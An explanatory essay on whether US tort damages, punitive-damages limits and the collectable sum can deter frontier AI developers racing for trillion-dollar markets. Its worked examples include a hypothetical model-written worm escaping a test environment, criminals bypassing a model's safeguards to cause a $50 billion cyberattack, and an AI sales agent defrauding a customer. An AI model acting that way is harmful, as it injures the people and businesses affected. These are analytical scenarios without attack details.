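# Comparing plausible damage awards with the market value of winning a frontier AI race

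## The comparison and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. If one of these systems injures people or destroys property, the victims can sue the developer for money. Many lawyers and economists hope the prospect of these lawsuits will make developers careful before any harm occurs.

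Plausible damage awards are far smaller than the market value of winning a frontier AI race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the market values of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the low trillions of dollars, while American courts rarely order anyone to pay even a few billion. A company racing for a business of that size might treat a billion-dollar judgment as a running cost. Whether it does depends largely on what it would have to give up to avoid the judgment, which is usually much less than the whole business.

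### Torts and damages

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. A driver who carelessly runs into a cyclist commits one, and so does somebody who scratches a neighbour's car with a key. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the wrongdoer (the defendant) and, if the suit succeeds, wins damages. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures can change by statute.

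Most tort suits rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a company's researchers, while testing a model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines worldwide. The owners could recover their losses if they showed that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. A court would consider expert advice, industry practice and whether the company had broken a safety statute.

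Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to a short list of unusually dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Courts seldom add to the list, and whether frontier AI belongs on it is an open question. Ramakrishnan concludes in the 2026 law-review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

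Legislatures could make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would do so when a frontier system kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion of property damage. California's S.B. 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, instead requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law does not focus on making these companies pay for harm.

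Compensatory damages are the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to cover the victims' losses. In theory, they leave the victim indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter, and under current law a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to get them. The punitive ratio is punitive damages divided by compensatory damages in the same case.

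The collectable sum, K, is the most that claimants could get from the developer and its insurers, whatever the court awards. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Harm is uncompensable if nobody could pay an award for it, or if it leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Human extinction is the obvious case, but much smaller disasters can also be uncompensable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil puts a million deaths in this category because the award would bankrupt the company and the families would never receive most of the money.

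### How the threat of paying deters

Releasing a powerful model earns money for the developer and puts strangers at risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats this one as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Liability shifts the cost back to whoever created it. Drivers who know they will have to compensate any pedestrian they hit have a reason to skip unnecessary trips, keep their speed down and stay off their phones. They take these precautions before any accident because they expect to pay for one, and a court judgment matters mainly because it sustains that expectation.

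In an ideal world, with perfect information and courts that work as intended, the result is what economists call the efficient level of care. Trout gives the standard definition: people add precautions up to the point where the next one would cost as much as it saves society. A company that cares only about profit makes a narrower calculation. It takes a precaution when the damages it can expect to save are at least as large as the cost of the precaution. In symbols:

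**Δq × P × L × d ≥ c**

A baker whose delivery van has worn brakes faces the same choice on a small scale. The figures below are assumed.

| Symbol | Meaning | The baker's van |
|---|---|---|
| Δq (risk reduction) | How far the precaution lowers the chance of causing the harm, in percentage points | New brakes cut this year's chance of injuring someone from 3% to 1%, so Δq is 2 points, or 0.02 |
| P (payment probability) | The chance that a harm, once it has happened, ends in a payment | Half of injured people sue and win, so P is 0.5 |
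| L (liability) | The payment, if it comes; never more than K | $100,000 |
| d (discount factor) | What a dollar paid at the later date is worth today | The case takes several years, and a dollar paid then is worth 80 cents now, so d is 0.8 |
| c (cost of the precaution) | The direct expense plus whatever the delay gives up | $700 for the brakes and $300 of missed deliveries, so c is $1,000 |

The left-hand side comes to $800, less than the $1,000 the new brakes cost, so the baker keeps the old ones. The new brakes would spare other people an expected loss of $2,000 (0.02 × $100,000, taking the payment to equal the injury). The $800 is lower than the $2,000 only because some victims never collect and the others wait years to be paid. The break-even liability, L*, is the payment at which taking the precaution and skipping it are equally profitable. For the baker, it is $125,000.

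For an AI developer, a precaution might be three more months of testing before release. Most of c would then likely be the value of the lead over rivals that the developer gives up, rather than salaries and computing time. That value depends on the prize, which is the developer's value if it leads the race minus its value if it does not.

The test counts only money paid to claimants, which makes liability look weaker than it is. Ramakrishnan cites research in which a lawsuit's damage to a company's reputation deters more than the judgment. The test also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies keenest to release may be the ones that most underrate the danger, so Δq would look small to them whatever its true size. Leaving out this possible error makes liability look stronger than it is.

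### One precaution at a time

A developer deciding whether to take one more precaution weighs a known cost today against an award it will probably never have to pay. A large award is a fraction of a percent of the developer's valuation, but that ratio doesn't show that liability cannot matter, because no developer chooses between paying the award and giving up its existence.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The table applies the test to each step up, on the generous assumption that the developer would certainly and immediately lose all its assets (P and d both equal 1, and L is $5 billion).

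| Step | Extra cost to the developer | Expected payment it saves | Expected harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to basic | $10 million | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $20 million | $800 million |

The developer stops at the basic regime, though each further step prevents far more harm than it costs. This looks absurd when we compare totals, because potential damages of forty times the company's assets lead it to take only the cheapest precaution.

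A developer worth $1 trillion that faces the same choices and expects a court to award $5 billion would also buy the basic regime and nothing more. The award is half a percent of its value, but every figure in the middle two columns stays the same. Valuation matters only indirectly. A richer company can pay more, which raises K, and a company with a more valuable lead loses more by waiting, which raises c. The effect on c can be very large. If a three-month delay cost the trillion-dollar developer $2 billion (assumed) and cut the risk by one percentage point, even a certain and immediate payment would have to reach $200 billion before the delay paid for itself.

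The choice of liability rule also changes the arithmetic. In the table, the precaution lowers only the chance of harm, which fits strict liability. Under negligence it can also lower P, because a developer that took more care is more likely to persuade a jury that it took enough. If the advanced regime cut the chance of losing in court from 100% to 20%, the expected payment would fall from $50 million to $5 million. The $45 million saving would then exceed the regime's extra cost of $40 million. Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning to defend negligence over strict liability for catastrophic harm. That defense depends on juries being able to tell an advanced regime from a basic one, so it is safer to start with the simple test and then adjust for the extra incentive from negligence.

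### How central should tort law be?

Weil wants AI governance to rely mainly on tort law, with other instruments covering what it misses. His main argument is that a regulator would have to know which steps make a system safe in order to write good rules, and at present even the leading developers do not know. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to search for those steps itself, and to wait if it cannot find them. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and delays its model for six months until better tools for inspecting it arrive. He thinks only strict liability has this effect, because under negligence a developer need only adopt established practices. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find the decision to release a dangerous model negligent in itself. For harm that cannot be compensated, Weil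 would have courts award punitive damages after near misses.

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Several of their reasons bear directly on P, d and L. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, which lowers P. A suit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, which lowers d. Judges are sometimes reluctant to impose enormous liability, and no company can pay more than it has, both of which limit L.

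In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects lawsuits to take years and probably to end in fines "inconsequential to these companies". He means ordinary fault-based suits against a single company. He still wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems and personal liability for executives, but he would rely on regulation for most of the prevention.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, doubts that the size of the payment is the main problem. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut answer is no, because for many of these companies falling behind competitors is a more vivid threat to survival than a rare and uncertain lawsuit. This intuition about c is plausible, but he does not estimate the lead's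 dollar value. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways that making developers pay for risk does not fully capture.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article with two others, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* later that year that detailed regulation might be premature and that policy should build on the common law of torts. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he called liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate its own risks too closely, since whatever it finds may help a plaintiff. Larger awards would not remove that incentive and could strengthen it.

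So the arithmetic cannot decide the whole dispute. But Aguirre's "inconsequential" is a claim about size, and so, in large part, is Weil's confidence that developers would slow down if they expected to pay. Both become checkable once the symbols have numbers. The calculation goes in this order:

1. Estimate the compensatory damages a court could award for a given harm.
2. Add punitive damages, within the legal limits.
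3. Cap the total at the collectable sum, K.
4. Allow for delay and for the chance of never paying, using d and P.
5. Value the prize, and work out how much of it a particular precaution puts at risk.
6. Find the break-even liability, L*, and compare it with the capped total from step 3.
7. Check the answer against what AI developers have paid so far.
8. Repeat the calculation for proposals that would make liability larger or bring it forward.

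## Estimating the compensation a court could award

Estimating an award involves counting the people hurt and the property damaged, valuing each loss, and subtracting the losses the law does not compensate. Subtracting those losses can affect the estimate much more than how each loss is valued. In a large cyberattack, it may reduce the total by nine-tenths.

In the RAND study *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that AI developers face considerable exposure under existing law, particularly if they skip rigorous safety procedures. They also expect courts in different states to disagree on important points. An attack that does damage in forty states could lead to suits under forty bodies of law, so a single national figure is at best an average over the possible answers to questions that judges have yet to decide.

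### Deaths, injuries and property

Property damage is relatively easy to value. A court normally awards the cost of repair, or the property's market value if repair would cost more. An injured person can claim medical bills, lost earnings and a sum for pain, but juries have little guidance in setting the sum for pain. Someone who needs decades of nursing care may recover more than the family of someone who died.

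After a death, the claim belongs to the victim's family and estate. The rules differ by state, but damages mainly cover the money and household work the victim would have provided, the family's loss of companionship, and any pain the victim felt before dying. Most states award nothing for the victim's own loss of life. Some also cap awards for pain and grief.

Suppose a 40-year-old who was killed would have contributed $50,000 a year to a family for another 25 years, and the discount rate is 2%. That support would be worth about $976,000 today. If the jury adds $1 million for companionship and pain, the award comes to roughly $2 million. The death of a retired person with no dependants might bring far less, because nobody has lost financial support.

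Regulators use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department derives the figure from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

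A regulator decides how much to spend on preventing a death when nobody yet knows who will die, while a court compensates particular survivors for what they have lost. For 1,000 deaths, the assumed award above gives $2 billion and the regulator's figure gives $14.2 billion, but only the award belongs in an estimate of damages. The gap also weakens deterrence, because even a developer that expected to pay every family in full and at once would have reason to spend only about a seventh as much on preventing a death as a regulator would think worthwhile.

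### Purely financial loss

Most of the damage from a cyberattack is likely to be lost business, the kind of loss that courts are least willing to compensate under tort law. Lawyers call it pure economic loss when the claimant has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) gives the example of a careless truck driver who brings down a bridge, cutting customers off from a restaurant. The bridge's owner can sue for the damage to the bridge, but the restaurant generally cannot sue for the lost customers.

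Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's summary of this part of the law, gives two main reasons for refusing such claims. People who deal with each other can settle in a contract who bears a financial loss. Where there is no contract, one careless act could expose a defendant to claims with no clear limit.

The California Supreme Court based its 2019 decision in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* on the second reason. A storage facility outside Los Angeles had leaked gas for months, and businesses in a nearby suburb sued for the income they lost. The judges accepted that the losses were severe, but they saw "no workable way to limit geographically who may recover", as Courthouse News reported, and left it to the legislature to change the rule. Limiting who may recover would be even harder if the losses came from a worm that spreads through the internet.

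Some purely financial losses still belong in the estimate. Farnsworth thinks the broad version of the rule, that negligence never leads to payment for such losses, has too many exceptions to be useful. Clients can sue a careless accountant or lawyer, and some courts let fishermen recover such losses. He also calls the idea that these losses are "only money" mostly nonsense, since a large one can hurt its victim more than a small physical injury.

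The closest real case to an AI cyberattack is an outage that involved no attacker. In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective software update, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected Delta's arguments against applying the financial-loss rule but allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence, a far more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. Headlines on the ruling ranged from Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

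Delta's contract with CrowdStrike is another obstacle. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the contract excludes indirect and consequential damages, and that CrowdStrike expects to owe no more than single-digit millions of dollars. An AI developer's business customers may have signed similar contracts. No contract limits the claims of strangers hit by a worm, but they are in the same position as the restaurant beyond the bridge.

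Ramakrishnan wants courts to narrow this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. In his example, a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. Under current negligence law, the customer probably recovers nothing from the developer, which ordinarily has no duty to protect people from purely financial loss. If courts recognised the new duty, the estimate should include such losses. For now, it should leave them out or list them separately.

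### Proving fault and cause

Even if a loss is of a kind that courts compensate, the claimant recovers nothing without showing that the developer is responsible. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain that courts in negligence suits give a lot of weight to what others in the industry do. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer that skips the tests will have trouble defending itself unless it did something comparably rigorous instead.

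Claimants might avoid this question by suing over a defective product, since parts of product liability law do not require proof of carelessness. But Ramakrishnan found in 2026 that no state's courts had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treated it as a product, the law would not cover a model that the developer used only internally, or one that somebody stole. Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities is unlikely to apply to a cyberattack. According to Tech Policy Press, courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical harm, not of financial loss or stolen data.

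The claimant must also prove causation. This means showing that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and that a careful developer would have foreseen that sort of harm. If the attackers could have written the same worm with a rival's model, the developer will say that its own lapse made no difference. Investigators may also not be able to settle the facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the example of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, which involved a self-driving test car, and suggests that even a detailed investigation of such a crash may not show whether the cause was poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or a deeper flaw in the AI.

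Foreseeability is even harder to establish when a criminal uses the model to cause the harm. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), developers are likely to argue that a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has broken the chain of causation. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that most American courts would reject that argument if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, but that some would require it to have been especially foreseeable. Developers' own public warnings about misuse would help the claimant prove foreseeability, though the developer could respond that no such disaster had happened before.

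Abungu (2026) thinks the foreseeability test makes it too hard for claimants to win and would replace much of the case-by-case inquiry with simple rules that favour them. The proposal covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, so it would do little for businesses that lost income. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that prevents defendants from escaping liability by pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

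In most of these disputes, a developer that wins on either negligence or foreseeability pays nothing, and otherwise it pays the full award. The uncertainty about the outcome therefore belongs in P, the probability that a harm leads to a payment. Reducing the award as well would count that uncertainty twice. However, causation can reduce the award itself when only some claimants can trace their losses to the attack.

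### Sharing the blame

Once a jury has found the developer at fault, it usually has to decide how much of the fault belongs to others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules using a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%.

The victim can recover $99,000 in states that reduce the award by the victim's share of fault, but nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence, which bars recovery by a victim who is even slightly at fault. States also differ on how much each defendant owes. A owes only its own $1,000 under proportionate liability, but the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from A under joint and several liability. Many states use compromises between these rules that take effect when someone's fault reaches 50% or 51%.

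An AI developer would often be in A's position because it has money, while the attacker may be broke, in hiding or abroad. A developer with a modest share of the fault could therefore owe nearly all of the damages in one state and a small part of them in another.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They gave 199 American participants short descriptions of harms, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Depending on the measure, in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system.

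If real juries do the same, developers will pay somewhat less than the facts alone would suggest. But short written scenarios are weak evidence about a months-long trial over a national disaster. A more reliable finding may be that the participants rarely moved a party's fault across a legal threshold after learning how that would change the payment. An estimator can probably apply a state's rule without assuming that jurors will adjust their findings to avoid it.

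### The largest payments on record

We can check any estimate against the biggest American settlements, provided we separate money paid to injured people and businesses from money paid to governments.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than three million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP's first claims facility paid over $6 billion before June 2012, according to Claims Journal (2013). The court-supervised programme that followed awarded more than $12 billion to over 130,000 claimants. About 20,000 others settled separately for roughly $5.1 billion, according to the order that closed the programme (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *In re*, 2021). Private claimants therefore received at least $23 billion.

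Governments received about as much. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* itemises a civil settlement of $20.8 billion. The largest parts were $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, a $5.5 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act and $4.9 billion for the five states' economic losses. BP had also agreed to $4 billion in criminal fines, penalties and restitution. Fortune (2015) reported that BP could spread the Clean Water Act penalty over the years to 2030.

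BP expected the spill to cost it $61.6 billion, including expenses other than compensation, such as the clean-up. Tax deductions would reduce this to about $44 billion, according to AP's *Payments From 2012 BP Settlement $7.9B So Far*. An AI developer weighing a future award would care about the cost after tax deductions.

The 1998 tobacco settlement was far larger. It is usually put at $206 billion over the first 25 years, or about $8 billion a year, with payments continuing for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The money went to 46 states, which had sued over the cost of treating sick smokers. Smokers got nothing from it and had to bring their own suits.

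In the biggest opioid settlement, three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion over nine. Nearly all of the money goes to state and local governments, mainly for treating and preventing addiction. Settlements with other manufacturers and with pharmacies bring the industry's total to more than $50 billion.

| Settlement | Private claimants | Fines and public claims | Paid over |
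|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon (BP) | At least $23 billion | Up to $24.8 billion | Private claims about 10 years; civil penalty until 2030 |
| Tobacco, 1998 | None | About $206 billion | First 25 years |
| Opioids (distributors and Johnson & Johnson) | None | Up to $26 billion | Up to 18 years |

Deepwater Horizon is the only one of the three that provides much evidence about private compensation, and it is probably too high a benchmark for AI because no statute comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 covers cyberattacks. That act lets businesses recover profits they lose because a spill damages natural resources, even if the oil touches nothing they own. A hotel could claim for empty rooms, for example, even if its beach stayed clean.

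The tobacco and opioid cases suggest that an estimate limited to injured people and businesses may leave out governments, the claimants who collect the most. In the opioid suits, states and cities relied heavily on public nuisance, a claim over interference with the public's health or safety, and the RAND study treats it as a possible basis for suing AI developers too. But smoking and opioid addiction killed people by the hundreds of thousands over decades. An AI disaster would have to be very large or last very long to impose comparable costs on governments.

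### A $50 billion cyberattack

Suppose criminals bypass a model's safeguards and use it to write a worm that scrambles data at thousands of companies. Some hospitals lose their systems and 500 patients die. The total loss is $50 billion, mostly from interrupted business. These figures are all assumed.

| Loss | Amount | Can the victims recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost by companies that the worm never reached, because their suppliers or customers shut down | $20 billion | Generally not |
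| Income lost by infected companies whose equipment survived | $20 billion | Only if scrambled data is property damage |
| Restoring data and systems | $6 billion | Only if scrambled data is property damage |
| Ruined equipment, and income lost because of it | $3 billion | Yes |
| 500 deaths, at $2 million each | $1 billion | Yes |

The losses in the first row are like those of the restaurant beyond the bridge. The next two rows depend on whether scrambled data counts as damaged property. Courts have disagreed about whether it does, mostly in insurance disputes. If it does, $26 billion of losses become recoverable, because a company whose property is damaged can usually claim the income it loses as a result. The losses that the law might compensate therefore come to either $4 billion or $30 billion.

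Next, suppose claimants can't trace a tenth of those losses to the worm. The jury then puts 50% of the fault on the criminals, 30% on the developer for weak safeguards and 20% on victims who had ignored security updates. (For simplicity, the 20% applies to every claim, although the patients had no updates to install.)

| | Data is not property | Data is property |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of a kind the law compensates | $4.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
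| After removing the untraceable tenth | $3.6 billion | $27.0 billion |
| Award if the developer owes only its 30% share | $1.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Award if it owes everything except the victims' 20% | $2.9 billion | $21.6 billion |

A developer that loses in court might thus owe from 2% to 43% of the harm. In a state that imposes joint liability only on defendants with at least 51% of the fault, it would owe the smaller amount in its column. Even $21.6 billion is a little less than BP paid to private claimants, who had a federal statute supporting their claims.

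The legal status of data changes the estimate by a factor of seven or eight, and the rule on shared fault changes it by a factor of almost three. The value of a life hardly matters in this example, because doubling the award for every death would add at most $0.7 billion. In a disaster that mainly killed people, such as an engineered epidemic, the value of a life would matter most and the legal status of data least, so the estimator would do better to study what juries award to bereaved families.

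## Adding punitive damages within the legal limits

A claimant who wins compensation can also ask for punitive damages. They will add nothing if the developer was merely careless. If the developer was reckless, they could double the award or, at the extreme, multiply it by ten.

### What the claimant must prove

American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), that means gross negligence, reckless indifference to other people's rights, or worse. A person can be reckless by knowing about a high risk and going ahead anyway, or by knowing the facts that create the risk but not seeing how serious it is when a reasonable person would have.

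If a developer's testers reported that a new model could write working computer worms, and its executives released it unchanged to beat a rival by a month, a jury could well call that reckless. The motive would also count against the developer, because the Court regards cutting corners for profit as more blameworthy than recklessness alone.

States add their own requirements. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and a company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. Florida courts typically refuse punitive damages against manufacturers whose products meet industry standards, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of the carmaker Tesla. Under a rule like that, a developer that cuts its testing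 short when all its rivals do the same might have to compensate its victims but not pay punitive damages.

A company that compares its expected damages with the cost of a precaution in writing may also create evidence against itself. In a 1973 memo, a General Motors engineer estimated that deaths from fuel-fed fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A Los Angeles jury heard about the memo in 1999, in a suit by six people burned when a Chevrolet's fuel tank exploded, and awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The economist Kip Viscusi later found in experiments that mock jurors gave carmakers little credit for weighing costs against lives, and made larger awards against those that used a higher value of life.

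### Four Supreme Court decisions

Until the 1990s, the US Constitution placed almost no practical limit on the size of a punitive award. That changed with the US Supreme Court's decision in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW for $40,750.88 in 1990 and learned nine months later that the company had repainted part of it before the sale. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly one thousand repainted cars BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive.

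The Court gave judges three guideposts for reviewing punitive awards:

1. How reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.
2. How the punitive award compares with the harm the plaintiff suffered or could have suffered.
3. How the award compares with civil penalties for similar misconduct.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the second guidepost much more specific in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a crash in Utah that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for $50,000, the limit of his policy. Instead it went to trial, assuring him that his assets were safe, and the court entered a judgment against him for $185,849. State Farm's lawyer then suggested that Campbell and his wife put "for sale" signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the full judgment, but the couple sued over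 how it had treated them and were awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court threw out the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed maximum but said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. A higher ratio might be acceptable if a particularly egregious act had caused only a small financial loss. When compensation is already substantial, the limit might be as low as 1:1.

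In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a jury may consider harm to people outside the lawsuit when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm. The distinction is hard to apply. The widow of Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker, had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other Oregon smokers like him. The ruling did not reduce her award. Oregon's highest court upheld it again on procedural grounds, and the US Supreme Court let it stand in 2009.

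The last of the four cases arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker's captain, who had relapsed into drinking after treatment for alcoholism, left the bridge just before a difficult turn. The ship struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up, at least $900 million on restoring natural resources, $303 million on voluntary settlements with private parties, and $125 million on a criminal fine and restitution.

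More than 32,000 fishermen, Alaska Natives and landowners also sought punitive damages. The jury awarded them $5 billion in 1994. An appeals court reduced this to $2.5 billion, which *The Lessons of the Supreme Court's Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory* (Sebok, 2008) calls the largest punitive award ever made in a federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court then limited it to $507.5 million, the amount a lower court had set as the relevant compensation. Exxon also had to pay interest, which nearly doubled that sum.

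The Court chose 1:1 because studies showed that the typical jury award was slightly below that ratio. But *Exxon* was decided under maritime law, which federal judges make themselves, so it does not bind a state court hearing a suit over an AI system. Law Journal Newsletters' *Supreme Court Speaks Again on Punitive Damages* (2008) predicted that the decision would strengthen the case for 1:1 elsewhere, but noted that some lawyers would limit it to shipping.

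| Case | Compensation | Punitive award the Court reviewed | Final punitive award | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | $50,000 | 12.5:1 |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | $9 million | 9:1 |
| *Williams* | $821,000 | $79.5 million | $79.5 million | 97:1 |
| *Exxon* | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | $507.5 million | 1:1 |

Only in *Exxon* was the compensation anywhere near what a large AI disaster might involve.

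### Why a court cannot match the punishment to the prize

Even if a $5 billion award would not worry a company chasing a trillion-dollar business, the company's wealth does not allow a jury to exceed the constitutional limit on punitive damages. Utah's highest court justified the $145 million award against State Farm partly by the insurer's "massive wealth", but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument: "The wealth of a defendant cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional punitive damages award." A large company has the same right as a small one to know in advance how severe a penalty might be.

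Suppose two developers, one worth $5 billion and the other $2 trillion, are equally reckless and each causes $100 million of harm. At a ratio of 9:1, each could face up to $900 million in punitive damages. That is 18% of the first company's value and 0.045% of the second's.

A defendant's wealth can still affect the size of an award, up to the ceiling. In the *Exxon* trial, for example, the judge told jurors to consider the defendants' financial condition. Alaska comes closest to tying punitive damages to the value of winning. If a defendant knowingly did harm for financial gain, state law allows punitive damages of up to four times that gain. But a state statute cannot override the Constitution, and a developer would surely argue that four times the value of winning an AI race bears no relation to the harm.

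### The economists' multiplier

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out a different basis for punitive damages in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). A company that pays for only one in every twenty harms it causes will take too little care, unless the one payment covers all twenty. Total damages should therefore equal the harm divided by the chance that the company is held liable:

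**Total damages = harm ÷ P**

When compensation equals the harm, the correct punitive ratio is 1/P − 1, where P is the payment probability, assuming a developer held liable will pay. If P is 5%, total damages should be 20 times the harm and the punitive ratio should be 19.

The table applies this to an assumed harm of $10 billion, all of which the law compensates.

| Punitive ratio | Total damages | Expected payment if P is 5% | P at which the expected payment would equal the harm |
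|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| 1:1 | $20 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| 4:1 | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| 9:1 | $100 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| 19:1 | $200 billion | $10 billion | 5% |

Even with a 9:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the developer expects to pay for only half the harm. The shortfall would be larger if the law left some losses uncompensated, as it does in most cyberattacks.

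A court would struggle to award the multiple the formula requires. The Campbells had evidence that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, but the Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm they had suffered. If P is low because most victims never sue, the multiplier also makes the developer pay one plaintiff for harm it did to the others, which is very close to what *Williams* forbids.

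The Court has left some room for the economists' reasoning by accepting, in both *Gore* and *Exxon*, that a higher ratio may be justified when wrongdoing is hard to detect. That might apply to a developer whose model had helped with thousands of small frauds unnoticed, but nothing suggests that the Court would accept a 19:1 ratio on billions of dollars of compensation.

The formula does not always produce large awards. Polinsky and Shavell thought that Exxon should have paid no punitive damages for deterrence, because the grounding of a supertanker could not be hidden and the company was certain to be held liable. The same would be true of a spectacular AI disaster that was easily traced to one developer. The formula also gives no reason to charge a richer company more. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents,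 however much winning the race is worth.

Polinsky and Shavell's theory is hard to apply in practice because it depends on P, which nobody can measure well for a kind of accident that has never happened. If a jury multiplied damages by 20 when the true chance of liability was 50%, the developer would expect to pay ten times the harm and might abandon useful products.

### Fair notice and erratic juries

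The Supreme Court's main argument for limiting punitive damages is fairness. A civil jury can impose a far larger penalty than a criminal court without the protections of a criminal case, where a fine must fall within a range set by statute and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *State Farm*, the most relevant state penalty for fraud was $10,000.

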